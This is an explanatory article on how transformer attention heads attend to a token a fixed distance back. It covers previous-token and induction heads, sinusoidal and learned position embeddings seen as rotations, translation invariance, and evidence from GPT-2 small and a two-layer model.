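# How attention heads find a token at a fixed distance: learned and built-in rotations of position

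## Attention scores, positions and heads that look a fixed distance back

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. At every position, a head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can attend to. In many heads this division depends on what the tokens are, but some heads put most of their attention on the token a fixed number of positions back, usually one, whatever the text. The explanation is largely geometric and depends on how a trained network stores positions and what a single matrix can do with them.

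### From token vectors to attention

Write $x_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$. A head has two weight matrices that settle where it attends. The first, $W_Q$, turns the vector of the attending token into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$; the second, $W_K$, turns the vector of each candidate token into a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. The attention score is the dot product of the two. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, one can skip the queries and keys and multiply the two matrices together once and for all:

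$$M = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top M x_j .$$

The matrix $M$ is the head's query–key map. It is as wide as the token vectors but has low rank, because queries and keys usually have only 64 or 128 dimensions. It doesn't have to be symmetric, so the score of token 3 attending to token 2 can differ from the score of token 2 attending to token 3.

Two steps turn scores into attention. The causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$, so that no token attends to a later one. The softmax then exponentiates each remaining score and divides by the total of its row:

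$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}} .$$

Standard implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension, as in the formula in *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025). This divisor is constant, so one can fold it into $M$.

For example, suppose the tokens in "the cat sat" have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let $W_Q$ be the identity, so that queries equal token vectors, and let $M = W_K$ have the rows (−2, 3) and (1, −1). The keys are then (−2, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0).

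| Attending token | Score for "the" | Score for "cat" | Score for "sat" | Attention after mask and softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | 3 (masked) | 1 (masked) | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat | 1 | −1 | 0 (masked) | 0.881, 0.119, 0 |
| sat | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.035, 0.705, 0.259 |

The highest score in the table, 3, is for "the" attending to a later token, so the mask removes it and "the" can attend only to itself. In the last row, "cat" scores one point higher than "sat" and therefore gets $e$ (about 2.7) times as much attention. Only differences between scores within a row matter, because adding a constant to the whole row leaves the softmax unchanged. The head uses the attention weights to average the tokens' vectors, multiplies the average by two more matrices, and adds the result to the attending token's vector.

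### Heads with a fixed offset

The offset is the distance $i - j$ between the attending position $i$ and the attended position $j$. In a square grid of a head's attention weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token, all pairs with the same offset fall on one diagonal. A fixed-offset head puts most of its attention at one offset whatever the tokens are, so it shows up as a bright line parallel to the main diagonal. When the offset is 1, the line runs immediately below the main diagonal and the head is called a previous-token head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identified a previous-token head in a model's first layer by looking for this line. Earlier, *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) catalogued diagonals in the encoders of translation models, which have no causal mask, and found heads that attend to the preceding token,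 the following token, and sometimes the token two back.

Models with hundreds of heads are hard to inspect by eye, so the usual method is to average the attention along each diagonal. The toy head follows content, but in the original sentence its averages happen to look like those of a previous-token head, with 0.460 at offset 0, 0.793 at offset 1 and 0.035 at offset 2. If we reorder the text as "cat the sat", "sat" still gives 0.705 of its attention to "cat", which is now two places back.

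Researchers therefore often test heads on many texts, or on nonsense. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, through three open models: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head as fixed-offset if its average attention at some offset reached 0.1, leaving out the first four positions because the opening tokens of a text receive unusually high attention. All three models had such heads at offsets below five. When the team replaced the prompts with random tokens, the averages mostly stayed about the same or rose, which is good evidence that these heads respond to distance and not to meaning.

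A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would average a little over 0.001 at offset 1 in texts of that length, so the threshold of 0.1 is far above chance. But a head can pass with nine tenths of its attention elsewhere, so the threshold is much looser than "most". With a lower threshold, Cheng and colleagues also saw faint lines at offsets above 1,000, with averages of around 0.001, against roughly 0.0004 for an even spread over 6,000 tokens. *WavePrune* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires the attention at the offset to be close to 1 at nearly every position. Neither cut-off seems to mark a natural boundary. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored heads on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, and the scores of the leading previous-token heads fell gradually, with no gap after the first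 few. Most of those heads were in the middle layers.

Offset 1 is the best-studied case. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they often saw heads attending one token back but not heads attending two back. They suggested that two previous-token heads in successive layers can together look two tokens back, since each moves information one token forward. This doesn't fully explain how newer models do it, because one of the heads that Cheng's team found in Qwen2.5 has an offset of 2.

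### What a previous-token head is for

Language models need to know which token came just before another, at least to read words that the tokenizer has split into pieces. The best-understood use of this information is in predicting repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" occurs twice in a text, as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "D", the sensible prediction is "urs", because "urs" followed the first "D". To make this prediction, a head at the second "D" should attend to the first "urs" and copy it.

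A single head working alone on the original token vectors has no way to do this. The score $x_i^\top M x_j$ depends on two vectors only, those of the attending and the attended token, and the vector of "urs" holds nothing about the "D" in front of it. Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the first "urs" attends one place back and adds a trace of "D" to the vector of "urs".
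2. In a later layer, a second head at the second "D" forms a query that matches keys carrying a trace of "D". Its score peaks at the first "urs", and the head copies "urs" forward as a prediction.

The second head is an induction head, and the pair is an induction circuit. Given text of the form A B … A, the circuit leads the model to predict B, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a two-layer model and showed that it repeats sequences of random tokens, which stored statistics about English could not explain. They later found that a software bug had affected their diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram kept the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads, but showed that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore a minimal version, and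 trained models can include additional heads.

How much hangs on the previous-token step? Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, supplied it by hand. They changed the architecture so that each key became a blend of a token's own key and the key of the token before it, with a blending weight that each head learned for itself:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

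where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. An ordinary one-layer model improves little at prediction as the text gets longer, an improvement that the team measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. With blended keys, one-layer models did improve in this way, and deeper models acquired the ability earlier in training. The same team removed induction heads from small models without other kinds of layer, and almost all of the improvement disappeared. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational. The experiment with blended keys bears most directly on the previous-token head, because it changes only what that head would otherwise provide.

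### Where position comes from

None of this explains how a head finds the previous token. If token vectors contained no information about position, a head in the first layer would give two copies of "the" the same score, even if one were one token back and the other six hundred. The causal mask provides some information about order, since later tokens can attend to more tokens than earlier ones, but it does not change the scores of the tokens it leaves unmasked.

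*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) compares the two main ways designers have given models position information. An absolute position embedding is a vector added to the token's vector before the first layer, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ depends on the token and $p_i$ on its position. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sine and cosine waves for $p_i$, while OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned its position vectors in training. A rotary embedding, or RoPE, instead rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position just before the dot product, so that position enters the score as a difference of angles. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RoPE, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the default in many large language models.

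GPT-2 small, the version used in much of this research, has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. Nothing in its design makes the vector for position 8 resemble the vector for position 7, but training arranged the vectors in order along a smooth curve. Plotted along their three main directions of variation, they form a helix. Adam Yedidia showed this in a 2023 post, following work by Adam Scherlis in 2022, and Ning and colleagues found the same shape in GPT-2's intermediate layers after averaging over many passages from books. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reported a similar structure in GPT-2 and several other models, where the positional part of the internal vectors occupies few dimensions, forms a continuous curve with wave-like components, and lies nearly at right angles to the part that carries context. So a head can,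 in principle, read position with little interference from content.

In a model with absolute embeddings, the part of the score that depends on position alone is $p_i^\top M p_j$. For a previous-token head that relies on this part, it must be largest at $j = i - 1$ for every $i$. If the previous token is to get 99 per cent of the attention while all other visible tokens tie for second place, its score before the softmax must be about 6.4 higher than theirs at position 7, where there are six others, and about 11.1 higher at position 700, where there are 699. A table pairing each position with its predecessor would need a separate direction for every entry, but a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 dimensions for 1,024 positions. The matrix $M$ is also the same throughout the text, so one set of weights has to pick out the previous token at both position 7 and position 700.

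## Why one linear map can pick out one distance at every position

A single matrix can pick out one distance at every position if moving one token changes every position vector in the same way. The original transformer's sine and cosine waves have this property. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave these waves frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. They noted that, for any fixed distance $k$, the vector $k$ positions away is a linear function of the current one, and hypothesised that this would make it easy for models to learn to attend by relative position. They did not work out what weights a head would need.

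### A shift is a rotation

Take a cosine and a sine of the same frequency $\omega$ as the two coordinates of a point:

$$p_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i).$$

The point lies on a circle of radius 1, and each token step turns it by the angle $\omega$. The matrix

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

turns any point by $\theta$, so $R(k\omega)$ moves every position vector on by $k$ steps: $R(k\omega)\,p_j = p_{j+k}$. Two textbooks, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), derive this from the angle-sum identities. The entries of the matrix contain $k$ and $\omega$ but not the position itself.

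The remaining step is to put this rotation where the query–key map $M$ stands in the attention score:

$$p_i^\top R(k\omega)\, p_j = p_i \cdot p_{j+k} = \cos\big(\omega(i-j-k)\big).$$

The score is highest, at 1, when the offset $i-j$ equals $k$. With $\omega = 1$ and $k = 1$, for example, a token at position 7 scores 0.54 with itself, 1 with the token at position 6, 0.54 with the token at position 5 and −0.42 with the token at position 4. A token at position 700 gets the same scores at the same offsets. Rotating the key forward by $k$ steps has the same effect as rotating the query back by $k$ steps, because the dot product depends only on the angle between the query and the key.

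A head can use many planes at once, each with its own frequency $\omega_f$ and weight $a_f$. Its score is then a sum of cosines:

$$K(i-j) = \sum_f a_f \cos\big(\omega_f(i-j-k)\big).$$

This is the head's positional kernel, the part of its score that depends on position alone. The map has to turn each plane by a different angle, $k\omega_f$, so that all the cosines peak at the same offset. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, build a one-step map in this way and take its powers to get two steps, three steps and so on. (Their text describes a step back, while the formula in their appendix takes a step forward. The two are transposes of each other, and which one a head needs depends on whether it acts on the query or the key.)

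### Which maps ignore absolute position

A score is translation-invariant if it depends on the offset and not on where in the text the two tokens stand. To see which maps have this property, give the block of $M$ that acts on one plane four free entries, $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second. Multiplying out gives

$$\tfrac{a+d}{2}\cos\omega(i-j) + \tfrac{c-b}{2}\sin\omega(i-j) + \tfrac{a-d}{2}\cos\omega(i+j) + \tfrac{b+c}{2}\sin\omega(i+j).$$

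The first two terms depend on the offset, and the other two depend on the sum of the positions. The latter two vanish only if $a = d$ and $b = -c$. The map is then a rotation multiplied by a constant, with two degrees of freedom, a size $r$ and an angle $\varphi$. Its score is $r\cos(\omega(i-j)-\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the phase. Setting $\varphi = k\omega$ puts the peak at offset $k$.

The two discarded degrees of freedom form a scaled reflection. If $a = 1$, $d = -1$ and the other entries are zero, the score is $\cos\omega(i+j)$, which depends on absolute position. With $\omega = 1$, the previous token's score is 0.91 when the attending token is at position 7 and −0.76 when it is at position 8. Entries of $M$ that connect two planes of different frequencies also make the score depend on absolute position, so a translation-invariant map has no such entries.

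Translation invariance depends on the embeddings and the linear map together, and for sinusoidal embeddings a whole family of maps gives it. Papers often describe absolute embeddings as lacking this property, including *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) and Wennberg and Henter's *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021). In *TENER*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) proved that the plain dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the distance between them, but argued that the query and key weights destroy this property. They illustrated this with two random matrices, whose scores showed no clear pattern. This is expected, because a random matrix is almost never made of scaled rotations, so the example doesn't show that a trained matrix must fail too.

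Musat and colleagues give a partial reason to expect training to find one of these maps. In their artificial tasks, the blocks of tokens in a sequence have random position offsets, so shifting the positions leaves the data statistically the same. The average gradient must then commute with every such shift, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Matrices that commute with all these rotations are themselves scaled rotations within each plane, so a map that starts in this form keeps it during training. The proof assumes, among other things, that all token and position directions are at right angles. It doesn't show that a map that starts in another form will reach this one, although that happened in their experiments.

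Ordinary training data has no random offsets, and models trained on it can depend heavily on absolute position. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) trained translation models with sinusoidal embeddings on sequences of ten joined sentences, then tested how well the models translated the first sentence after it was moved to the end. With ordinary training, the move lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.8 to 20.7. When all positions in each training sequence were shifted by a random amount, the score fell only from 28.5 to 27.1. Both models had embeddings that allow translation invariance, but only the one trained with random shifts came close to it. The test concerns whole models, not single heads.

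### Lines, parabolas and circles

Circles are not the only codes with a linear shift. Suppose the position vector is $(1, j)$, so that positions lie along a straight line. The matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(k, 1)$ turns it into $(1, j+k)$, and the remark about linear functions holds here too. A head still can't use this code to find the previous token. Whatever the four entries of $M$ are, the score has the form

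$$(\alpha + \beta i) + (\gamma + \delta i)\, j,$$

which is a straight line in $j$ for any given $i$. It rises or falls steadily, so its maximum is at one end of the visible text, at the current token or the very first one. On a circle the same recipe works because rotation keeps all the vectors the same length. Among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with $p_i$ is $p_i$ itself, so the score peaks where $p_{j+k}$ coincides with $p_i$.

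Adding a third coordinate, $j^2$, bends the line into a parabola, and this code does work. A head can then compute

$$2(i-k)\,j - j^2 = (i-k)^2 - (i-j-k)^2.$$

The left side contains only products of one query coordinate and one key coordinate, so a matrix can produce it. On the right, $(i-k)^2$ is the same for every $j$, so it has no effect after the softmax. The other term is largest at offset $k$, and the neighbours on either side score exactly 1 less, at every position. The parabola also never repeats, which is an advantage over a circle.

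The drawback is that the vectors become very long. At position 1,000 the third coordinate is a million, and the head has to compute a difference of 1 from terms about that large. Dividing the position numbers by 1,024 keeps the vectors short but shrinks the difference to about one millionth, so the weights would have to be a million times larger. Many models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length before it reaches a head. After rescaling to the same length, the vectors for positions 700 and 701 differ in direction by only about two millionths of a radian, whether they started on the line or the parabola.

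Readers discussed this point under Yedidia's post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), which did not settle why training would produce a helix. One commented that a line is a helix that doesn't curve and should work equally well. Another argued that a model with limited room must curl the line up to keep neighbouring positions apart, and that layer normalisation may remove a straight-line code. The calculation supports the second view and also shows that a line fails even with plenty of room, because its scores have no peak in the middle.

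Adding a linear term that slightly favours later tokens can still help a circular position code, because it lowers the score at offset 1 only a little and the score at offset 600 much more. The lengthwise coordinate of a helix can supply this term if normalisation leaves enough of it.

### Sharpness and near-repeats

The score must peak sharply enough at the right offset to separate the target from nearby tokens. In a plane of frequency $\omega$ with a weight of 1, the target scores $1 - \cos\omega$ more than its immediate neighbours. This gap is 0.46 at $\omega = 1$, the highest frequency that Vaswani and colleagues used, but about 0.00002 for a wave that repeats every 1,024 tokens.

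With a weight of 1, the fast wave gives the target $e^{0.46}$, or 1.6, times as much attention as each neighbour after the softmax, and the slow wave gives it 1.00002 times as much. For the target to get 100 times as much attention as each neighbour, its score before the softmax has to be 4.6 higher, which requires a weight of 10 on the fast wave or about 245,000 on the slow one.

The fast wave has a different weakness. It repeats every 6.28 tokens, so a token six places beyond the target scores only 0.04 less than the target. Seven turns take 43.98 tokens, so at 44 places beyond the target the difference is only 0.00016, far too small to matter. A head with this wave alone would spread its attention over positions about six tokens apart.

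Slower waves can break the tie. With frequencies of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, each given a weight of 1, the token 44 places beyond the target now scores 1.40 less than the target, because the second wave is far from its peak there. But all three waves are almost back at their peaks after 628 tokens, where the gap from the target's score is about 0.05, out of a possible 6. The token six places away also still scores closer to the target than the immediate neighbour does, with a gap of 0.22 against 0.46.

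The table lists every attention weight large enough to matter when a previous-token head uses these kernels. The last kernel uses 32 waves, one for every eighth frequency in the 512-dimensional embedding of Vaswani and colleagues.

| Waves in the kernel | Weight on each | Lead over the nearest neighbours | Share for the previous token, 100 tokens visible | Share, 700 tokens visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
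| Period of 1,024 tokens | 10 | 0.0002 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| $\omega = 1$ | 10 | 4.6 | 8% | 1% |
| $\omega$ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 | 10 | 4.6 | 76% | 39% |
| 32 waves from 1 down to about 0.0001 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 99% | 99% |

In the third row, with 700 tokens visible, the near-repeat 628 places further back gets 24 per cent of the attention. A slope of 0.1 per token in favour of later positions, which a helix could supply, would raise the previous token's share from 39 to 92 per cent. With 32 waves, no slope is necessary. Tokens two places from the target score 18 lower than the target, and more distant ones score lower still, so almost all the remaining attention goes to the target's two immediate neighbours. The same weights therefore work at position 7 and position 700. The lead of 11.1 calculated earlier for position 700 assumed that all the other tokens tied for second place, but a smaller lead is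 enough when the kernel falls off quickly.

Near-repeats can cause problems for other position circuits too. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism for measuring the distance between two positions on a curve, which requires that the curve never come close to crossing itself.

### Telling earlier from later

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which scores two vectors the same in either order, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when we swap them. For a rotation the split is

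$$R(k\omega) = \cos(k\omega)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \sin(k\omega)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the score splits in the same way:

$$\cos\big(\omega(i-j-k)\big) = \cos(k\omega)\cos\omega(i-j) + \sin(k\omega)\sin\omega(i-j).$$

The symmetric part alone can't distinguish one token back from one token ahead. Yan and colleagues proved this for the plain dot product, which is the case $k = 0$, and considered it a serious defect for finding names in text, where it matters whether a word comes before or after "Inc." Their own model's position vectors use the relative distance directly, so the sine terms change sign with direction. In a language model, the causal mask removes the later tokens, but a symmetric kernel with positive weights still peaks at the current token, and the antisymmetric part is needed to move the peak back.

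For a fast wave, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are comparable in size. At $\omega = 1$ and $k = 1$, their coefficients are 0.54 and 0.84. For the wave with a period of 1,024 tokens, they are 0.99998 and 0.006, so its one-step rotation is almost a symmetric matrix. The small antisymmetric part still determines where the score peaks. From offset 0 to offset 1, the symmetric part of the score falls by about 0.00002, while the antisymmetric part rises by about 0.00004. If the matrix were rounded to its symmetric part, the head would wrongly appear to attend to its own position.

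Over short distances, the sine part of a slow wave resembles the line because it is nearly proportional to the offset, and the cosine part resembles the parabola because it falls with the square of the offset. A head can therefore attend to the previous token without using a one-step rotation. It can use the sine part of slow waves, with a negative sign, to make scores rise towards later tokens, and use fast waves, also with a negative sign, to lower the current token's score. Under the causal mask, the previous token can then have the highest score. This map also consists of scaled rotations and is translation-invariant, but its phases differ from $k\omega$, and without the mask it would generally not peak at offset 1. Only the head's weights or its scores before masking can show which method it uses.

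### Content, normalisation and learned vectors

Real token vectors contain content, $e_i$, as well as position, so the score has four terms:

$$x_i^\top M x_j = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j.$$

The first term compares the contents of the two tokens. The second lets a token's content favour certain absolute positions, and the third lets its position favour certain content. The fourth is the positional kernel. *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same expansion for the simpler case where position vectors are part of the query and key directly, without $M$. In that case, the fourth term is a sum of cosines centred on offset 0, and a head needs $M$ to move the centre.

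In a fixed-offset head, the first three terms must vary less across candidate tokens than the kernel does. Position and content lie nearly at right angles in trained models, which helps but is not enough, because $M$ could still turn position directions into content directions. Musat and colleagues show why training in their setting does not make $M$ mix the two. Half a turn in every plane reverses the sign of all the position vectors, and so of the second and third terms. Since the randomly shifted data are as likely after the half-turn as before it, the average gradient on the mixed entries of $M$ is zero. For ordinary models, Wennberg and Henter drop the mixed terms as an approximation, following Ke and colleagues (2021). When they replaced all token vectors with the vocabulary's average, the first-layer scores of ALBERT, a text encoder, were roughly constant along each diagonal, as translation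 invariance requires.

Each plane takes up two dimensions, so the size of the head limits how many planes it can use. The kernel with 32 waves would fill a 64-dimensional head and leave no dimensions for content.

Layer normalisation causes a subtler problem. It divides each token's vector by a number that depends on the token's content, so position vectors that started out equal in length become unequal. A neighbour's vector can then score higher than the target's, despite pointing the wrong way, if it is long enough. It would have to be 85 per cent longer than the target's with $\omega = 1$ alone, 3.5 per cent longer with the 32-wave kernel, and only 0.002 per cent longer with the 1,024-token wave alone. Most of the 32-wave kernel's fragility comes from its slow waves, which raise the peak but barely increase its lead over neighbouring positions. Normalisation doesn't interfere with the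 rotation itself because, as Musat and colleagues point out, turning the position part leaves the mean and length of the whole vector unchanged, provided that the position directions satisfy certain conditions and the layer's learned scaling factors have a compatible form.

Learned position vectors raise the same difficulty even before normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues found that they performed almost identically to sinusoidal vectors in translation, but learned vectors only roughly follow a regular curve. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* found a helix in a small model with 1,024 positions, with exceptions at both ends. The first position had small, negative dot products with its neighbours, the last lay near the centre of the plot, and early positions had longer vectors than later ones. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026)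 examined pre-trained vectors and found that the nearer of two positions had the more distant vector in 25.4 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 50 per cent expected for random vectors. This is limited evidence of irregularity, because vectors on a perfect circle would also produce many such reversals if the circle repeated within the text.

Position embeddings that are only roughly regular can be enough to make a model roughly invariant to shifts in position. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) shifted the positions of three short prompts in GPT-2 and found that the most likely next token stayed the same for moderate shifts, although this invariance was weaker than in models with rotary embeddings. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports nearly invariant kernels in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

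The sharpness of the attention is harder to explain. According to Yedidia's post, the three dimensions of the helix account for 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors. Even if the helix made ten full turns over the 1,024 positions, the target's score would exceed its neighbour's by only 0.002 at a weight of 1. A head that relied on the helix alone would need a weight of more than 2,000 to give the previous token 100 times as much attention as each of its neighbours. The vectors' lengths also differ by far more than a fifth of a per cent, which is the most that such a small gap allows.

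## How heads in models with absolute embeddings find the previous token

Some heads in GPT-2 small attend almost entirely to the previous token, although the model's position helix is too smooth for a head to pick out that token easily by matching positions. Experiments on small trained models suggest two methods. In direct matching, the head's score peaks at offset 1, as it does for a one-step rotation. In the slope method, scores rise towards later tokens, but the causal mask excludes future tokens and a penalty lowers the current token's score, so the previous token scores highest. Much of the evidence comes from blog and forum posts, and part of it consists of plots of what heads do, without changes to the model to test why.

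### Running a head on positions alone

A head that matches positions directly should still find the previous token when its input contains no words. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes this test on a model with two layers of attention heads and no other layers. This is the small model with the position helix mentioned earlier. The dot product of two of its position vectors falls with distance and then oscillates, as a sum of a few cosines would. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* suggests, only as an intuition, that the heads move between positions by a rotation.

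The model's previous-token head is L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, both counted from zero). When scores were computed from position vectors alone, L0H3 at position 8 gave its highest score to position 7. Positions 6 and 8 came next with roughly equal scores, and the others scored much lower. After the softmax, position 7 had nearly all the attention. A one-step rotation would produce this pattern of scores, because its kernel falls off equally on both sides of the peak.

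Another head in the same layer looks two tokens back. Using position vectors alone, it gave about 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. Taking logarithms shows that the token two back scored 0.75 higher than the previous token and 1.77 higher than the token three back. If every plane peaked at exactly offset 2, these two gaps would be equal. A parabola through the three scores peaks at offset 1.8, so the head may rotate positions by slightly less than two steps, which the architecture allows. Irregularities in the learned position vectors could also make the gaps unequal.

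Adding token vectors blurs both patterns. On random tokens, L0H3 split its attention mainly between the previous token and position 0, where a beginning-of-text marker attracts attention because of its own token vector. The current token and the token two back each received about 0.07 of the attention. The other head's attention spread over roughly the last five tokens. Layer normalisation is a likely cause if this model applies it before its heads, as most models do. Suppose a token vector and a position vector are equally long and at right angles. Their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either, so rescaling it to the standard length shrinks the positional part of both the query and the key by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This halves every difference between positional scores, so a token that would have received 100 times as much attention as its neighbour receives only 10 times as much.

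The start of the text is also an exception, because L0H3 at position 1 does not attend to position 0 when its input is position vectors alone. The model also fails to copy a pair of tokens that begins at position 0. When a random pair A B stood at positions 1 and 2 and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. With A at position 0, the probability was about 0.000007. L0H3's failure may not explain the copying failure, because the head's average pattern looks normal once the input includes token vectors. The model's training texts probably all began with the marker, in which case it never had to copy anything from position 0.

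These runs replace the whole input, so they test what L0H3 can do with position alone, but they don't show that it uses a rotation. The scores of later positions, which the mask removes, would help settle whether it does.

### Local kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer

GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads. In the first layer, a head's key is approximately the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part $P_j$ that depends on the position. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns this sum into a product. The attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is therefore

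$$a_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{l \le i} \pi_{il}\, c_{il}}, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot P_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot P_l}},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the exponential of the content part of the score. The fractions $\pi_{ij}$ are the positional kernel after the softmax. They are the attention that the query would pay if every visible token were the same. To compute them, one fixes a query, takes its dot product with the positional part of every key, and applies the softmax. A token with 0.1 in the kernel can still draw level with one that has 0.5 if its content factor is five times larger. Layer normalisation makes the split only approximate, but the scale it applies is nearly constant in GPT-2 small.

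Heads 3, 4 and 7 of the first layer have local kernels, which concentrate on the last few tokens. The kernels of heads 5 and 11 spread almost evenly over the whole text, and the other seven heads have kernels that decay slowly. For queries taken from a chapter of the Bible, the local kernels kept nearly the same shape from one position to the next, so they are close to translation-invariant.

We can measure a kernel's width as $1/\sum_j \pi_{ij}^2$, which equals $m$ when the kernel is spread evenly over $m$ tokens. The two-layer model's look-back-two head has a width of 2.3 when computed from position vectors alone. Local kernels in GPT-2 small cover around five tokens, so they restrict a head to a neighbourhood rather than a single offset.

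These kernels use the whole query, including its content, and therefore combine two of the four terms in the expansion of the score. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, separated all the terms for GPT-2's first layer using only its weights. They found six, because GPT-2 adds a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. Its dot product with a key favours some tokens regardless of which token is attending, and this preference has a content part and a position part. (Keys also have a bias, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it.)

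In heads 1 and 7, which the team examined in detail, the position part of the query-bias term rises steadily along the text. It depends only on the attended token's position, but combined with the causal mask it favours nearby tokens, because the latest visible tokens are also the nearest. A straight-line rise also preserves translation invariance, because moving both tokens 100 places along raises every score on the line by the same amount, which has no effect after the softmax. The term that compares two positions is wavy, with high scores for nearby tokens and more peaks farther away. Adding the line lowers the distant peaks relative to the nearby ones so much that they almost disappear after the softmax.

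The team then compared these predictions with the model's attention on web text at position 500. Head 1 didn't match its prediction, but head 7 attended to the nearest tokens, much as predicted. Position alone would make head 1 attend to the current token, but its content scores range from about −50 to over 100, while its position scores vary by only about 40.

Content also matters in head 7. Its content scores range from −35 to 31 and favour tokens that complete a word, such as "sap" before "iens". Head 7 thus attends to related tokens nearby, so it isn't strictly a fixed-offset head. When Kamoda and colleagues subtracted one term at a time from the scores, subtracting the two terms that mix content with position changed the attention less than subtracting the other four. This gives some support to Wennberg and Henter's decision to leave out the mixed terms.

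The same analysis suggests why the last position vector is odd. In GPT-2, the scores that compare positions follow a similar pattern for attending positions 1,019 to 1,022 but are all near zero for 1,023. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that this position received no useful training because the text ended there, leaving no next token to predict. This could also explain why the two-layer model's last position vector lies near the centre of its helix. An untrained vector would not be evidence of whether heads rotate keys forward or queries back, although the post on that model's position vectors tentatively took its location as a sign that they rotate keys forward.

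### Blurring the positions

In 2023 Adam Yedidia, who had described the helix in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, tested whether GPT-2 small's previous-token heads need exact position vectors. He replaced the vectors in each group of ten consecutive positions with their average. The current and previous tokens then have identical position vectors nine times out of ten, and a head that matches these vectors directly can't distinguish the two positions.

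The averaging hardly changed the attention patterns of the heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 on a sample of web text. In a prompt that required the model to copy one of two words from earlier in the text, it still gave the right word a probability above 99 per cent. Its performance broke down only with groups of about 50 to 100. This is causal evidence, since Yedidia changed the input and observed the effect, and it counts strongly against the idea that these three heads match the original vectors directly. However, he showed only a few example prompts and plots, and did not measure the effect over many texts.

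The model therefore needs another way to distinguish neighbouring positions, and the causal mask can provide one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that in 2022 Haviv and colleagues successfully trained transformers with causal attention and no position embeddings. Yedidia proposed that some early heads in GPT-2 small attend roughly evenly to the preceding tokens and so write finer position information into the vectors that later layers read.

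This could undo his averaging. Suppose an early head takes an even average over the last ten tokens. At each step, one token from the old group of ten leaves this window and one from the new group enters it. The average therefore moves a tenth of the way from the old group's vector to the new one's, and the ten positions become distinguishable again in equal steps. A head that averages over the whole text also separates them, although its steps get smaller as the text gets longer. Many heads in GPT-2 small's second layer have broad kernels of the kind required, but this doesn't establish whether its early heads average in either of these ways.

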